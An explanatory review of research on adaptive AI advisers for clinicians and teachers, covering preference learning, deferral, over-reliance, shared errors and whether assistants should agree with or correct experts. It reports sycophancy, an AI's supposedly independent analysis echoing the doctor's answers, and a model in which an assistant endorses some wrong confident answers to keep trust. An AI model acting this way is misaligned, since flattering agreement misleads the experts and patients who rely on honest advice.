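# Adaptive AI assistants for clinicians and teachers: do they improve joint decisions?

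## What is an adaptive assistant, and how is a joint decision judged?

An adaptive assistant is an AI adviser that changes its advice, or the way it gives that advice, based on data about the person it advises. A fixed assistant treats every user alike and does not change with use. With both kinds, the professional makes the final decision. For example, a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis and then makes her own, or a teacher reads a drafted comment and decides whether to send it. A joint decision is one that an expert makes after seeing AI advice. Adaptation is meant to improve these decisions more than a fixed assistant would.

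AI medical scribes are a clinical example. They draft a note from the conversation between clinician and patient, and the clinician corrects it before signing. Each correction records something the clinician would not accept. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) worked out how to train the drafting model on these corrections. They sorted the edits in 30,000 de-identified patient encounters from more than 50 specialties, then designed filters that keep the useful edits and undo the rest. Real edits are not public, so their training experiments used semi-synthetic ones. A language model made these edits by rewriting AI drafts of hospital summaries until they matched what a clinician had written about the same patient.

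The classroom example comes from a probability course at Stanford University. While grading, teaching assistants saw two AI-written comments on each student's answer and could send one, edit it or write their own. Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech, in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, retrained their model on those choices after each assignment and used the updated version for the next one. They ran the system in two offerings of the course, each with roughly 300 students.

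Neither system adapts to an individual. The Stanford model pools the choices of 13 to 15 teaching assistants, and Jeong and colleagues filter out "personal" edits, such as a taste for bullet points. An assistant can adapt to a profession, a team or an individual, and evidence about one of these does not necessarily apply to the others.

### What an assistant can learn about its expert

Both examples concern what the expert prefers. They use preference data, which record which AI outputs an expert chose, edited or rejected. In the Stanford course, a comment that a teaching assistant sent unchanged counted as preferred over the one she passed over, and a comment she edited or wrote herself counted as preferred over both originals. Training then raised the probability of the preferred text relative to the other text, while a penalty limited how far the model moved from its starting point.

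An assistant can also learn where the expert errs. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, built an adviser for settings in which the expert commits to an answer before the AI comments. It needs data on the expert's past decisions, their confidence in them, and how often they change their answer when contradicted. It uses these data to estimate whether its own answer is more likely to be right than the expert's, and whether the expert would accept it. It gives no advice when the expected benefit is too small. A less accurate model can therefore be the better adviser if it is more accurate on the cases this expert tends to get wrong. They tested the method on real datasets with simulated expert behaviour, so it remains a demonstration in principle.

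An assistant can also adapt when and how it helps. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained what is in effect a support policy, a learned rule for what kind of help to show, to whom and in which case. The policy chose among no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, and help on request. It based the choice on how uncertain the AI was, what the person already seemed to know, and how much that person enjoys thinking. It learned which option worked best from the records of 142 participants who had received the four options at random while choosing exercise prescriptions.

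All of this depends on inferring things about people from their behaviour, which is easy to get wrong. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns against treating a clinician's response time or style of correction as a measure of competence, since hard cases, fatigue and an unfamiliar interface also slow people down. People also change, and researchers call it co-adaptation when the assistant learns from the expert while the expert learns from, or about, the assistant. The idea is popular, but the evidence for it is thin. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works, of which seven involved adaptation on both sides and only eleven observed people beyond a single episode.

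### Where the idea came from

Buçinca and colleagues place their work in the tradition of adaptive interfaces, software that adjusts itself to a user's abilities, device or task. Preference learning has a separate origin. In the method Christiano and colleagues established, people compare two outputs, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and further training steers the main system toward outputs with a high predicted reward. Other researchers later applied this method to language models. The Stanford course used direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and trains the main system directly on the compared pairs.

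The interest in an expert's errors owes most to learning to defer, a method that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced. Earlier researchers, Chow and later Cortes and colleagues among them, had studied models that may decline to answer when unsure. Those methods charged the model a flat penalty for each case it declined, which amounts to assuming that whoever picks up the case is equally good at everything. Madras and colleagues replaced the flat penalty with the expert's own expected error. Training minimises the sum, over all cases, of

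(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (expert's loss),

where s is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it keeps it. Their illustration is a skin-cancer model that does badly on melanomas without pigment. Caution suggests passing those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor does even worse on them, the model should keep them. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, later showed how to train the predictor and the rule for passing cases on together, using only samples of the expert's decisions.

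An AI adviser leaves every decision to the expert, who may take the advice or ignore it. This differs from deferral, in which the model decides some cases without the expert. Only advice produces joint decisions in the sense used here, but unlike deferral, it requires the expert to judge, case by case, whether the AI is right.

### A preference is not a correct answer

In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) imagine three clinicians responding to a program that recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that cuts hospital admissions for heart failure by about a quarter, for a 67-year-old patient. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training agrees with the guideline but has never started the drug, so he overrides the program and refers the patient to a cardiologist. The third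 clinician accepts out of habit, as she does with 95% of the program's recommendations.

Only the internist's decision is much evidence about the drug, because the override came from a gap in skill and the other acceptance came from habit. Counting all three as votes would give two for the drug and one against. Money can also distort the record, since a clinic that charges per visit earns more from the referral. If 35 of 50 primary care clinicians override the recommendation because they doubt their own skill, a program that treats overrides as judgments against the drug will stop recommending a treatment that patients need.

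Singh and colleagues propose to estimate each clinician's capability, κ, separately for each area of medicine. In their model, the probability that a clinician prefers an alternative *a* to the recommendation *r* is

σ( β(κ) × [R(*a*) − R(*r*)] ),

where R is the true value of an action for that patient in that setting, σ converts any number into a probability, and β rises with capability. When β is close to zero the choice is nearly a coin toss whatever the drug's merits, so the program should learn little from it. The proposal grew out of a working deployment, but Singh and colleagues have so far published the framework without a test of its predictions.

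An expert's correction can also be right but unsuitable for training a model. Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes in their collection contain at least one addition that nothing in the model's input supports. The clinician may have correctly added a new laboratory result or something she remembered from a conversation, but a model trained to produce such additions from the old inputs alone will learn to make them up. In the training experiments with simulated edits, learning from the raw edits increased unsupported content. Filtering out the unsupported and personal edits kept much of the improvement and largely avoided this harm.

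The gap between preference and correctness matters more for some tasks than for others. A biopsy can show whether a mole was malignant, but no similar test can show whether a comment on a student's proof should sound warmer. One clinician in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* wanted more cautious wording by default because "we tend to hedge more in medicine", and for a choice like that the profession's preference is close to being the standard. Most real tasks involve both correctness and preference. A comment on a probability problem can be kind and mathematically wrong, so Woodrow and colleagues scored correctness and positive tone separately. Their automated judge, itself a language model, gave the teaching staff's comments 0.85 out of 1 for correctness and the trained model's 0.93. Either the staff or the judge made mistakes, and in both cases that is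 a reason not to treat any one party's approval as proof of correctness.

### What to compare a joint decision with

To judge an adaptive assistant, researchers need to compare the decisions an expert makes with it to those made by the expert alone, the AI alone, and the expert with a fixed assistant. The comparison with the expert alone shows whether advice helps at all, and the comparison with the AI alone shows whether the expert's involvement adds anything. Only the comparison with a fixed assistant shows how much adapting helps, because a good fixed assistant might have produced the same gain.

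Whether an assistant counts as improving joint decisions can depend on the baseline. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they saw a fixed assistant's answers. But the published counts imply that the assistant was right on 87.5% of the same occasions, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time.

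Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, name four possible results. Augmentation means that the person does better with the AI than without it, and impairment means that the person does worse. Automation means that the AI should decide alone. Complementarity, the most demanding result, means that the expert and AI together do better than either does alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested for complementarity in experiments with more than 1,500 participants, at a time when favourable results came mostly from settings where the AI alone would have beaten the team. Across the 106 experiments in a meta-analysis that Moghaddam and Alipour cite, human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better partner alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity relative to a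 set of cases with known answers, so achieving it does not establish how well the pair will do on the next patient.

Pairs fall short through two kinds of mistake. Over-reliance, which many researchers call automation bias or deference, means accepting AI advice that is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting or underweighting advice that is right. To tell them apart, researchers need the expert's answers before and after the advice. Chanda and colleagues collected both. Physicians who were initially wrong adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time, and those who were initially right rejected wrong advice 64.6% of the time, compared with 100% on both measures for a perfect pair.

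Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved when these behaviours produce complementarity. If a pair always keeps an answer on which the expert and AI already agree, it beats the AI alone exactly when the expert's justified overrides outnumber the unjustified ones. It beats the expert alone exactly when switching to the AI's answer corrects more decisions than it makes wrong. Both conditions depend on how the pair settles its disagreements, not on each partner's average accuracy.

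### Shared errors set the ceiling

A disagreement between a clinician and an AI is useful only if one of them is right. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, the clinician gets 20 wrong and the AI gets 15 wrong, including 5 that the clinician also gets wrong. If the pair always recognised which of them was right, they would get 95 cases right. Suppose a developer then retrains the AI to resemble the clinician, and it still gets 15 cases wrong, but 13 of those are now cases the clinician also gets wrong. The pair could then get at most 87 right.

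| Out of 100 cases | Original AI | Retrained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 78 |
| Only the clinician wrong | 15 | 7 |
| Only the AI wrong | 10 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 13 |
| AI alone, correct | 85 | 85 |
| Perfect pair, correct | 95 | 87 |

Retraining lowers the ceiling from 95 to 87, though the AI is no less accurate. It also makes complementarity much harder to reach. To beat the AI's 85, the pair must settle at least 16 of 25 disagreements correctly with the original AI, and at least 8 of 9 with the retrained one. Yet the retraining looks like progress to anyone who tracks acceptance, because on a yes-or-no diagnosis the clinician and AI now agree in 91 cases instead of 75.

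This can happen in several ways. One is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Another is a feedback loop, in which developers train an assistant on decisions that its own earlier advice influenced. But users may stop listening to an assistant that contradicts them where they feel sure. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) treats this conflict between correcting users and keeping them listening as a trade-off.

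Shared errors are common in practice. Campagner and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 21 endoscopists judged video clips of bowel lesions with a real AI tool. In 1,371 of 10,580 readings, about 13%, the endoscopist's first answer and the tool's answer were both wrong, roughly twice the number that independent errors would produce. On a second look, the endoscopists still reached the right answer in 245 of those readings, so the ceiling is not absolute. It assumes that the pair picks one of the two answers already given. Endoscopists using the tool were correct in 80% of readings, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the tool alone, so the pair achieved complementarity.

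Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, considered a user who does not know exactly how good the AI is, which describes most users. Let δ be the weakest link between the AI's signal and the truth that the user is prepared to assume, and γ the strongest possible link between the AI's errors and the user's own. In the simplest version of their model, the user can find a way of using the AI that is certain to help only if

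γ < δ × (share of noise in the user's own judgement).

The more the user's and the AI's errors overlap, the better the AI has to be relative to the user to improve the joint decision. Byun and Wilder found that people's and language models' errors were positively correlated on forecasting and social-science benchmarks. Prompting the models to look for what others had missed weakened the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Amin and colleagues describe how overlap can also do harm. A physician who forgets that the AI has already used the same test results will count that evidence twice, and even an informative AI can then leave her worse off than she would be without it.

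### Outcomes beyond the single case

Accuracy on a single case is the easiest outcome to measure, but it can miss the purpose of the decision. Singh and colleagues want each override stored with the patient's later outcomes, such as blood pressure after 30 days or a hospital admission within 90. In teaching, the corresponding outcome is what the student can do afterwards. Woodrow and colleagues' blind comparison asked ten current or former course staff which comments they preferred, so it did not measure whether students who read the comments understood independence better.

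A joint decision should also be judged by the time it takes. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that advice can improve a decision only by contradicting the expert's first answer, and contradictions take time to resolve. They therefore make their adviser weigh the expected gain from speaking up against the time the interruption would take. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of a fixed assistant in Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, the median visit took 16.43 minutes of a clinician's time with the assistant and 13.01 without. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much it improves decisions and how many patients are waiting.

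An expert's ability to work without AI is the outcome that takes longest to change visibly. A decline in this ability after working with AI is called skill erosion, or deskilling. An assistant can also improve unaided ability, and Buçinca and colleagues trained some of their support policies to do so. They measured unaided ability separately from accuracy during the task, using questions that participants answered afterwards without AI support. Researchers can score accuracy on every case, but they can measure unaided skill only by removing the assistant, so a study that never removes it will not detect deskilling.

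## How well do experts use an assistant that does not adapt?

There would be little reason to build an adaptive assistant if experts already got most of the value out of a fixed one. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) describes an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists examined chest X-rays of past patients. Sometimes they had only the image, and sometimes they also had the patient's clinical history, an AI model's predictions, or both. The model, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gave a probability for each of several abnormalities.

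Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the standard of correctness was the judgment of five experienced chest specialists who read the same cases. A finding counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%. This standard may differ from the truth, but it is probably closer to it than one radiologist's opinion.

The radiologists worked in three groups. In the first, 159 radiologists read different patients under each condition. In the second, 33 read the same 60 patients four times, once under each condition, with at least two weeks between sessions to let them forget the cases. In the third, 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings are the most informative because they show how a radiologist's view of the same patient changes when the AI's advice is added.

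On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of the AI's predictions and a radiologist's own would have scored 0.88. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's on average, but did not significantly improve their average accuracy. Clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%, so they could use extra information of a familiar kind. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

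On average the advice made little difference, because its gains and losses roughly cancelled out. It helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and did harm when the AI's prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure to begin with, and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was there.

### Two mistakes in weighing advice

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist's estimate changes after advice. They expressed probabilities as log odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence simply add up:

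log odds after advice = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds before advice).

Someone who weighs both sources correctly has b and d equal to 1. In the model that fitted the data best, the radiologists gave their own judgement nearly full weight (d = 0.87) and the AI's evidence only about a quarter (b = 0.26). This under-reliance wastes good advice, but it cannot explain why advice sometimes did harm. Agarwal and colleagues proved that a person whose only mistake is to underweight the AI does no worse on average with it than without it, because they still adjust their judgement in the right direction, but not far enough.

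The harm came from the radiologists' second mistake, treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence even though they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who has studied the image puts the probability at 20%. The AI then reports 40%, which looks like strong evidence for the condition because it is well above the 10% base rate. But if the AI's prediction reflects only a faint shadow that she already took into account, it adds nothing and she should stay at 20%. Instead, she gives her own view full weight and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, and moves to about 28%.

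This is the double counting that Amin and colleagues described in theory. In the experiment, uncertain AI predictions tended to raise radiologists' estimates when correct weighing would have lowered them. The researchers estimated that treating the AI as independent evidence would shift the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction in 21.5% of assessments.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide which cases, given how radiologists actually behaved and what their time costs. The best arrangement left most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its predictions, and few to a radiologist who did. If radiologists weighed the advice correctly instead of making the two mistakes, many more cases would be best decided by a radiologist with the AI. The experiment did not test whether training or long experience would correct those mistakes.

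### Who gains from the same advice

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues had concentrated on the probabilities radiologists gave for two broad findings, whereas Martin converted the probabilities into yes-or-no answers and covered 15 findings. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it, a gain of 0.52 percentage points, which means about one in 19 errors was avoided. In both analyses, the average benefit was small at best.

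Martin also looked at which radiologists gained more from the AI, based on their accuracy without it and their calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched how often she was right. A radiologist who is 90% confident on average and right 90% of the time is well calibrated by this measure. Among radiologists with similar calibration, those one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 points more from the AI. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more. Both results are plausible, because a weaker reader has more errors to fix and a reader who knows how far to trust herself can better judge when to defer to the AI.

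The calibration result, however, loses statistical significance under another common measure of calibration, and also when Martin looks only at the first and largest group of radiologists. The associations are also small compared with the variation in the gains, which had a standard deviation of 9.4 points across radiologist-patient pairs. The two traits would therefore be of little use in predicting whether an assistant's advice will help a particular radiologist with a particular patient.

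An earlier analysis of 140 of the same radiologists was even more discouraging. Yu and colleagues (2024) found, as Martin reports, that performance without the AI did not consistently predict who would benefit from it. Testing radiologists without the AI first would therefore have given an adaptive assistant little basis for predicting whom it would help.

### When the advice is wrong

The radiologists mostly erred by giving the AI too little weight. In other studies, clinicians have given it too much, and sometimes the same group has made both mistakes. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians in China listened to voice recordings and chose among seven categories, six of them diseases. One or two weeks later, they saw the same cases again, along with their own first answer and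 a card showing the AI's answer and its reasons.

The clinicians' overall accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%. It rose from 55.2% to 70.0% when the AI was right and fell from 38.6% to 29.9% when the AI was wrong. They gained overall because the AI was right about twice as often as it was wrong, and there is little sign that they could tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. When they disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 39% of the time if it was correct and 30% of the time if it was incorrect, a gap that could be due to chance. In 24 of the 102 readings where the clinician had been right and the AI was wrong, the clinician switched to the wrong answer.

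No group looked at the cases twice without the card, so some of these changes could come from the second look. But when the AI agreed with a correct first answer, clinicians changed that answer only 5% of the time, so a second look alone is unlikely to have produced all the switches to wrong answers.

A study of autism diagnosis found the same problem in a more extreme form, but its evidence is much weaker. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians four real cases each, two of them with software that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers deliberately included cases where the suggestion was wrong. Trainees were right 69% of the time when the software was right, and never when it was wrong. Clinicians who had finished their training were right 56% of the time when the software was right and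 67% when it was wrong. Participants' confidence was high whether or not the software was correct.

The published percentages imply that the zero rests on four decisions and the 67% on six. That is too few to estimate how often trainees defer, though the study still gives reason to worry about them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free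 advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the loss averaged roughly 28 points per altered case.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in a trial chose to look at the AI's advice. The trial shows that doctors with AI training still follow bad advice. It had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice made doctors perform worse than they would have alone.

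A better fixed design can reduce over-reliance. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a similar trial, with 72 doctors trained in AI, six cases and errors planted in three of the ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings varied by case but were the same for every doctor. Any assistant that adapts to individuals should have to outperform a fixed assistant with warnings like these, because recommendations alone are easier to beat.

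### Trainees and experts

In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025), 33 ophthalmologists diagnosed 154 photographs of the retina, first alone and then with an AI that listed the five most likely diseases and marked suspicious areas. When the AI's first choice conflicted with their preliminary diagnosis, trainees changed their diagnosis 75.4% of the time and experts 42.6%.

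Deferring a lot was a reasonable policy for trainees, given how often they were wrong alone and how good this AI was. Their accuracy rose from 51.5% to 75.5%, while overall accuracy rose from 58.4% to 73.2%. Every group ended between 72% and 76%, so the results don't support the view that trainees were gullible and experts sensible. Of all the changes people made, 70.4% corrected an error and 6.3% replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In 19.5% of the cases where people kept their first answer, they rejected advice that would have corrected it. Deferring as much to a worse AI would be a bad policy, and these figures don't show that trainees would notice the difference.

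Experts' reluctance to accept an AI's advice can also lead to errors, which are harder to notice because the expert's familiar answer stays in place. Less experienced doctors may resist advice too. In Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, an AI ranked the correct diagnosis first in 57% of 82 difficult endocrinology cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists, 23% for residents and 66% for the one senior specialist. Five junior specialists then reconsidered their diagnoses after reading the AI's. When they had been wrong and the AI disagreed with them, they reached the right answer between 35% and 47% of the time. The AI was also wrong in some of the cases they still got wrong, so these figures are not an exact measure of reluctance. Even so, they show that many of users' errors can remain uncorrected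 when the AI is much more accurate than they are.

Seniority is also a less reliable guide to who benefits than the retinal study suggests. In the voice study, the gain ranged from 13.3 points for postgraduate trainees to 3.3 for chief physicians, but Hou and colleagues found no clear difference when they formally compared less and more experienced clinicians. The study included only six trainees and six chief physicians, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

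### Experts with AI against AI alone

Many clinicians do better with an assistant than without one, but they can still do worse than the AI alone. A trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, made this problem widely known. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, doctors with conventional resources scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

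One possible explanation was that the doctors did not know how to use the tool. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, kept the same cases and scoring but changed how doctors worked with the AI. They instructed a custom version of GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, point out where its conclusions agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticise both. Among the 70 US doctors who took part, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% unaided and 82% after seeing the analysis.

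The AI alone averaged 87%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the doctors' scores with the AI, according to the trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025). That average is based on only 30 AI responses, five for each case. A structured workflow therefore seems to have closed most of the gap that Goh and colleagues found, without taking the doctors past the AI. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two trials had different participants and graders. Among doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after the AI's help and fell in 8%.

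An assistant's answers can evidently shift toward its user's even when nobody designed it to adapt. Everett and colleagues had told the AI to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer. But in a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI's second opinion was therefore partly a repeat of the doctor's own.

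The table sets these trials beside others described earlier. The measures differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Study and task | Clinicians alone | With the assistant | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campagner and colleagues, bowel lesions | 77% | 80% | 73% |
| Goh and colleagues, written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, same written cases | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
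| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology questions | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| Hou and colleagues, voice recordings | 50% | 57% | 67% |

Clinicians improved with the assistant in every row. They beat the AI only in the bowel study, where they were already better than the AI before using it. In the voice study, clinicians would have scored 67% by copying the AI in all 800 readings.

This fits the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in which pairs on average did worse than the better partner alone. In a more recent review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) judged the clinical studies too varied to pool. GPT-4 is now old, and as AI becomes more accurate, clinicians have fewer chances to improve on its answers. If the AI is right in 95 cases out of 100, only five overrides can be justified. Even if the clinician corrects all five errors, six mistaken overrides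 would make the pair less accurate than the AI alone.

The strongest trials of fixed assistants, though, are encouraging. In the Swedish mammography trial that Sánchez describes, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients with real-time AI and 40.4% without it. Sánchez concludes that AI helps clinicians with well-defined detection tasks but has not yet been shown to help with open-ended reasoning.

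How easily clinicians can check the advice is a more likely explanation than whether the task is detection or open-ended. The radiologists gained almost nothing, although reading a chest X-ray is also a detection task, while the doctors in Everett and colleagues' study gained on open-ended cases. An endoscopist can immediately look again at a patch of bowel highlighted on the screen, but a radiologist who sees "40%" beside an image has nothing further to inspect.

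### What test cases leave out

All the over-reliance figures above come from test cases with an answer key. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that such figures miss much of what AI does for clinicians. Most experiments count a recommendation as accepted or rejected, but in practice a clinician may follow part of it, or use it to explain a decision to a patient or colleague. Even a wrong diagnosis might prompt a test or an earlier follow-up that helps the patient, which an experiment that scores only the diagnosis would record as harm.

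This criticism is fair, particularly for the diagnostic trials. In a written case, the AI gets everything the doctor knows, already sorted into history, examination and laboratory results. That removes one of the doctor's main advantages, the ability to find things out and notice what matters. So the 92% that GPT-4 scored alone is weak evidence of how it would do with a patient who has not yet mentioned the important symptom. Similarly, in the radiology experiment, clinical history that the AI never saw improved the radiologists' readings.

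The problem remains despite this criticism. Sivaraman and colleagues themselves observe that many decision aids fall short of their aims outside the laboratory, so test cases may overstate an assistant's value as easily as they understate it. Over-reliance also does not seem to be limited to written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), a randomised study in which the AI made suggestions while the doctor was still talking to the patient, found signs of it too. Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring reliance, but to do so in realistic work and to measure the clinician's actual goals as well.

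### One form of advice does not suit everyone

The voice study suggests how much a better assistant could improve accuracy. The clinicians got 57% of readings right with the AI. They would have reached 80% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it. More persuasive advice could at best move them toward the AI's own 67%, and they would then get wrong the 102 readings in which they were right and the AI was wrong. To exceed 67%, the advice has to be convincing when the AI is right and easy to dismiss when it is wrong.

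Experts differ in what they need to use an assistant well. The average radiologist in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment needed to give the AI more weight and to understand that its predictions were based on the same evidence the radiologist had. A trainee who accepts whatever the software suggests may need to commit to an answer first, or to see no suggestion at all when the AI is unsure. Stronger wording might help the radiologist but would probably harm the trainee, and an assistant that does not adapt has to use the same setting for both.

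These studies only partly support adapting to the individual. They show that people respond differently to the same advice, but not that an assistant can predict those responses well enough to act on them. In the radiology data, skill and seniority seem to be poor predictors. When Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights separately for each radiologist, the results centred close to the common values, so nearly everyone may share some of the problem. A single correction, such as a warning when the AI is unsure, could then recover part of the loss without learning anything about the user. An adaptive assistant has to recover enough of the remaining loss to justify its extra complexity, and to do that it will probably have to learn from how each person handles advice rather than rely on their job title.

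## Should an assistant agree with the expert or correct them?

An assistant that can tell when an expert feels sure of an answer could challenge her confident mistakes, or it could leave them alone so that she keeps listening when she wants help. Hasan Amin, Ming Yin and Rajiv Khanna modeled this choice mathematically in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* and used the model to design an assistant that switches between agreeing with the expert and correcting her.

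Their model sorts cases by how the expert feels about them. When she is confident, she keeps her own answer whatever the AI recommends. When she is unsure, she follows the AI with probability r and otherwise keeps her own answer. The value of r depends on what the AI does in the confident cases:

r = 1 − d,

where d is the share of confident cases in which the AI contradicts her. If the AI contradicts her in 30% of the confident cases, she follows it in 70% of the unsure ones. The AI's accuracy does not enter into r, so a justified contradiction costs as much trust as a mistaken one.

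The pair's errors, or "team loss", are then

team loss = C + A + (U − A) × d.

Here C is the expert's errors on cases where she is confident, U is the errors she would make alone on cases where she is unsure, and A is the AI's errors on those same unsure cases, all as shares of the whole caseload. Advice cannot change C. If the expert always followed the AI when unsure, the loss would be C + A. The last term in the full formula is the extra loss from lost trust, because each time she ignores an AI that is better than she is, she falls back on her own higher error rate.

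### An example with 100 cases

Suppose an expert feels sure about 50 of 100 cases and gets 80% of those right. She gets 60% of the other 50 right, so alone she scores 70%. One AI is good at correcting her. It is right on 85% of the cases she is unsure about, but it contradicts her on 40% of the cases she is sure about. Another AI mostly agrees with her. It contradicts her on only 5% of the cases she is sure about, but it is right on only 65% of the others.

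| | Correcting AI | Agreeing AI | Switching between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts her when she is confident | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| She follows it when unsure (r) | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| AI right on unsure cases | 85% | 65% | 85% |
| Pair right on unsure cases | 75% | 64.8% | 83.8% |
| Pair right on all cases | 77.5% | 72.4% | 81.9% |

With the correcting AI, the loss is 10 + 7.5 + (20 − 7.5) × 0.40 = 22.5 errors in 100 cases, 5 of them due to lost trust. The agreeing AI keeps almost all of her trust, but its advice is barely better than her own judgement. The best result comes from showing her the agreeing AI's answers when she is confident and the correcting AI's when she is unsure.

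The formula also implies that the better an AI is at correcting, the more each contradiction lowers the pair's score, because the expert loses more by ignoring the AI. This applies even to an AI that is always right. The expert is wrong in 20% of her confident cases, so the AI would contradict her in those, and as a result she would follow it only 80% of the time when unsure. The pair would score 86%. An AI that was equally good on the unsure cases but repeated all her confident answers, including the mistakes, would bring the pair to 90%. Under these assumptions, an assistant can help more by endorsing some wrong answers than by always giving the right one.

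### Why one AI cannot do both best

An AI can be trained to agree with experts by matching their judgements where they are confident, and to correct them by matching the truth where they are unsure. Both kinds of training adjust the same internal settings, so a change that helps with one goal can hurt the other.

Amin, Yin and Khanna simulated a university admissions committee that was confident when judging privileged applicants and unsure when judging underprivileged ones. Test scores were the best predictor of success for privileged applicants, and school grades were the best for underprivileged applicants. A formula that gives test scores a fixed weight can suit one group, or neither if the weight is a compromise.

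They also proved a lower limit on the price of agreement. If training moves an AI a small step in the direction that reduces disagreement fastest, then for each unit of disagreement removed, its errors on unsure cases rise by at least

(λ/κ) × (distance from the best correcting AI ÷ distance from the best agreeing AI) × (−cos φ).

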